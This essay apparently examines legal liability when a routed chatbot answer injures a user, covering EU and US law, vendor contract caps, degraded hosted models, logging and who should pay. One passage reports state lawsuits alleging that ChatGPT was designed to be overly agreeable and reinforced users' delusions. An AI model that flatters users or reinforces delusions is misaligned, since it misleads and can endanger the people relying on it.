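American courts have also been reluctant to treat information as a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide, though it suggested that software might be different. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character Technologies over the design of a chatbot her son had used before his death. The judge also let her sue Google as the alleged maker of a component. The claim against Google is the closest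 parallel to a claim against a model's developer, but the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, could protect some of the companies. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Congress intended it for websites that carry their users' posts. A company loses the protection if it helped create even part of the information.

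A developer that runs its own model would have trouble arguing that someone else wrote the answer. So would the firm, if its standing instructions shaped the answer. The routing company has a better argument because it only passes on text from another company's system. But the user could instead sue it for its choice of model. In a 2024 case against TikTok, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 didn't protect a platform's own recommendations. The Supreme Court had avoided the question a year earlier, and neither case involved a router.

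### What the contracts do

The user has no contract with the router or the host, and under the Directive no contract can limit what a liable company owes the user. Contracts matter when a company that has paid the user tries to recover the money from the other companies.

OpenRouter's May 2026 terms limited its liability to $100 or the customer's payments over the previous year, whichever was higher, according to *OpenRouter Terms of Service*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. If the firm sent 500,000 requests at 2 cents each, it could recover about $10,000, or 5% of a $200,000 claim. ConductAtlas' *Indemnification* reports that customers must also cover OpenRouter's costs if their breach of its terms leads someone to sue OpenRouter. OpenRouter has changed its terms since May, so the current limits may differ.

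OpenRouter's *Terms of Service Enterprise* also disclaims liability for model providers' actions that affect a customer's "access to, or use of" a model. The clause is mainly about suspended accounts, but OpenRouter might argue that it also covers a host that ran a bad copy of a model.

Together AI, a large host, similarly limits its liability to one year's payments, according to ConductAtlas' *Together AI Terms of Service*. It promises up to $1 million if someone sues a customer over US intellectual property, but this doesn't cover injuries. Customers can recover more if the host was grossly negligent or acted deliberately, according to ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability*.

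Developers' terms also put much of the responsibility on the customer. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, the customer owns Claude's outputs, and Anthropic isn't responsible for other companies' features. OpenAI's *Service Terms* tell users of its healthcare product to "always verify" its output. Such a clause may help a developer against a hospital, but it wouldn't defeat a patient's claim under the Directive.

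The result is that a small application company can be fully liable to its users but recover very little from its suppliers.

### If the model were closed

If the router had picked a closed model such as Claude, the user could sue a large developer. Because that developer can still update its model, it couldn't escape liability by showing that the flaw appeared after release. The developer could still blame the firm if the firm's instructions had caused the problem, for example by telling the model never to include warnings.

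Customers who choose a closed model may be paying partly for a solvent developer. But liability adds to the developer's costs. If one answer in 20 million causes a $200,000 injury, the expected cost is one cent per answer. That is small compared with the 15 cents the earlier coding request cost on Fable 5.1, but it is half of the 2 cents the same request might cost on DeepSeek V4 Pro. If courts could collect only from developers of closed models, the law would make cheap open-weight models slightly more attractive.

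### If the router overrode the firm's choice

In the original case, the firm let the router choose. If the firm had instead approved two models and the router had used a third, the firm could argue that it never agreed to include that model in its product. Under the Directive, a manufacturer doesn't consent to a component merely by making it technically possible to connect one.

Even then, the firm would probably still be responsible, because it agreed to include the router, and the router malfunctioned. But the firm would have a much better claim against the router company, which could no longer say it was following instructions. If the firm had told the router to pick the cheapest model available, the router company would have a real defense.

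Breaking the firm's instructions could also help prove negligence in an American court. But the firm might still recover only a year's payments unless the contract or state law made an exception.

### If the host ran a degraded copy

If a host compresses a model to save memory, and this makes the model more dangerous in a way its developer hadn't foreseen, the host might count as the manufacturer of a substantially modified product. The developer could then argue that its own version was safe.

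The firm would still owe the user compensation. To hold the host responsible too, he would have to show that the compression caused the bad answer, because even a good copy sometimes makes mistakes. If the good copy gives dangerous advice with probability *p* and the degraded copy with probability *q*, then

share of the degraded copy's dangerous answers caused by the compression = (*q* − *p*) / *q*

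If the original model gives dangerous answers 1% of the time (*p*) and the compressed copy does so 10% of the time (*q*), compression caused 90% of the copy's dangerous answers. If *q* is 1.5%, compression caused only a third. American civil courts generally ask whether something is more likely than not, so the user would have to show that the copy was at least twice as likely as the original to give a dangerous answer. A European court could presume that compression caused the answer if the user showed that this was likely and that proving it would be excessively difficult.

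An expert could estimate both rates by asking each copy the same question many times, but only if the host still has the copy it used that day.

### The suits against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable, that it reinforces delusions and gives dangerous medical advice, and that OpenAI misled consumers about its safety. They want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. OpenAI says it has built protections for young users and will keep improving them. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) adds that OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits and earlier suits from Florida and British Columbia.

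These cases test whether a company is responsible for a harmful output when it trains the model, runs it, designs the application and advertises it to the public. OpenAI can't say that another company chose the model or ran a bad copy. The courts therefore have no reason to decide how several companies should share responsibility.

The states' claims also rest on consumer protection laws, which makes them even less relevant to the drain case. Whether OpenAI deceived consumers depends partly on what it told them. The injured user may never have heard of the open-weight model's developer, which told him nothing.

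The suits could still indirectly affect claims over routed answers. If a court held that Section 230 doesn't protect a developer from claims over its own model's answers, the user could cite that ruling against the developer of a closed model. If a court in one of the private suits ruled that a chatbot is a product, that could help him against the firm. Neither ruling would determine whether he could also sue the router. If the cases settle, as the Florida case did, they may produce no ruling.

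### Proving which model answered

The user can sue the firm without knowing which model answered, but must know this to sue the others. The firm must also know it to recover any money from them.

A useful record would include the question and the answer, the firm's standing instructions, the router's settings, the time, the host and the exact version of the model. The host and version are needed because two hosts can sell different copies of a model under the same name. The router and the host may not have kept the conversation, so the firm's own log may be the only complete record.

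Under the Directive, once the user has presented a plausible case, a company he is suing must disclose its relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product lacked logging that the law required. But a household assistant probably doesn't have to keep detailed logs, so a firm that never kept any might have nothing to disclose. The user could still ask the court to presume a defect because the case was too complex to prove, as long as he showed that a defect was likely.

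Another problem is that the records Anthropic required for Fable 5 last only 30 days, and he may sue years later. He must sue within three years of learning of the injury, the defect and who is responsible, and generally within ten years of the product going on sale.

Companies could keep proof for longer without storing everyone's conversations. For each answer, the host could sign a receipt containing the time, a fingerprint of the model file and another of the question and answer. A fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a file or text, and it changes if even one character changes. The firm would store the conversation, and the host would keep only the receipt. If the firm later produced a conversation that matched the receipt, neither company could plausibly deny what the model wrote.

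The receipt would prove only which file the host said it had used. A dishonest host could run a cheaper copy and sign a receipt for the original, unless the model ran in a sealed computing environment that can confirm which file is loaded.

### Who should pay

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In the drain case, that is probably the firm. It knows people will ask about cleaning products, and a filter costs it €3,000 a year, while the router would have to test hundreds of models on every kind of question. If the host had run a degraded copy, though, it could have found the problem with a cheap test before selling access.

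This approach gives the right company a reason to be careful, but courts would need to know what each precaution cost. It could also reward companies for not monitoring how models are used, since a routing company that keeps no records, or a host that can't read its customers' requests, can argue that it could not have prevented the harm.

Another approach makes whoever profits from a product pay for the harm it causes. The company can then include the expected cost in its price, so that all its customers share it. But in this case the developer and the modifier may have earned nothing from the request. In the earlier example of a dollar spent on an open-weight model, the router kept 5 cents and the host received the rest. Leaving aside the firm's own profits, a court that divided €200,000 in the same proportions would charge the router €10,000, the host €190,000 and the company that trained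 the model nothing.

Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, favors treating AI companies like other manufacturers. If a phone charger explodes, she said, "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages" (quoted in Stanciuc). That comparison works well for ChatGPT but is harder to apply when the assistant, the router, the host's service and the model come from different makers.

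Under the Directive, courts can hold all the liable companies responsible together. The user can collect the full €200,000 from any one of them, so he doesn't have to work out how they should divide the cost. The company that pays can then try to recover part of it from the others. Many American states limit this kind of liability, so a defendant there may owe only its own share.

The objection is that a company can end up paying for other people's mistakes. Suppose a court blames the modifier for 60% of the injury, the firm for 30% and the router for 10%. If the modifier and the firm have no money, the router pays everything. It might then drop small hosts and modified models, which would leave customers with fewer cheap alternatives to the big developers.

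Joint liability still seems the best of the three for the user, who had no say in how the companies arranged their business. If the companies then divided the cost according to who could have prevented the injury most cheaply, they would also have good reason to be careful. Current contracts work against this division by letting suppliers limit how much they reimburse the firm.

### When nobody can pay

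The firm may be too poor to compensate victims in full. Suppose it has assets of €25,000. The €3,000 filter would cut the yearly chance of a €200,000 injury by four percentage points, which is worth €8,000 to its users. But the firm can't lose more than €25,000, so the filter saves it only €1,000, and the firm has no financial reason to buy it. The economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment-proof problem" in 1986.

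If the firm goes bankrupt, the user could try suing the other companies, but the modifier may be anonymous and the developer may be in China. For manufacturers outside the EU, the Directive also makes importers and the manufacturer's official representatives liable, but it's unclear who counts as the importer of a file that a host downloaded from the internet. A large router company would then be an attractive target for a lawsuit, even if it had little to do with the injury.

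Governments could require application companies to buy insurance, and insurers might charge less to firms that filter answers and keep good records. The Directive also allows countries to set up compensation funds, preferably without public money, for people who can't collect damages from anyone.

A small charge on AI use could pay for such a fund. A tenth of a cent per million tokens would raise about $13 million a year at the volume OpenRouter handled in late November, 250 trillion tokens a week. That would cover 65 injuries at $200,000 each. The charge would be less than 1% of the average price per token. But careful and careless companies would pay the same rate, so the charge would do little to prevent injuries, and people who run models on their own machines would pay nothing.
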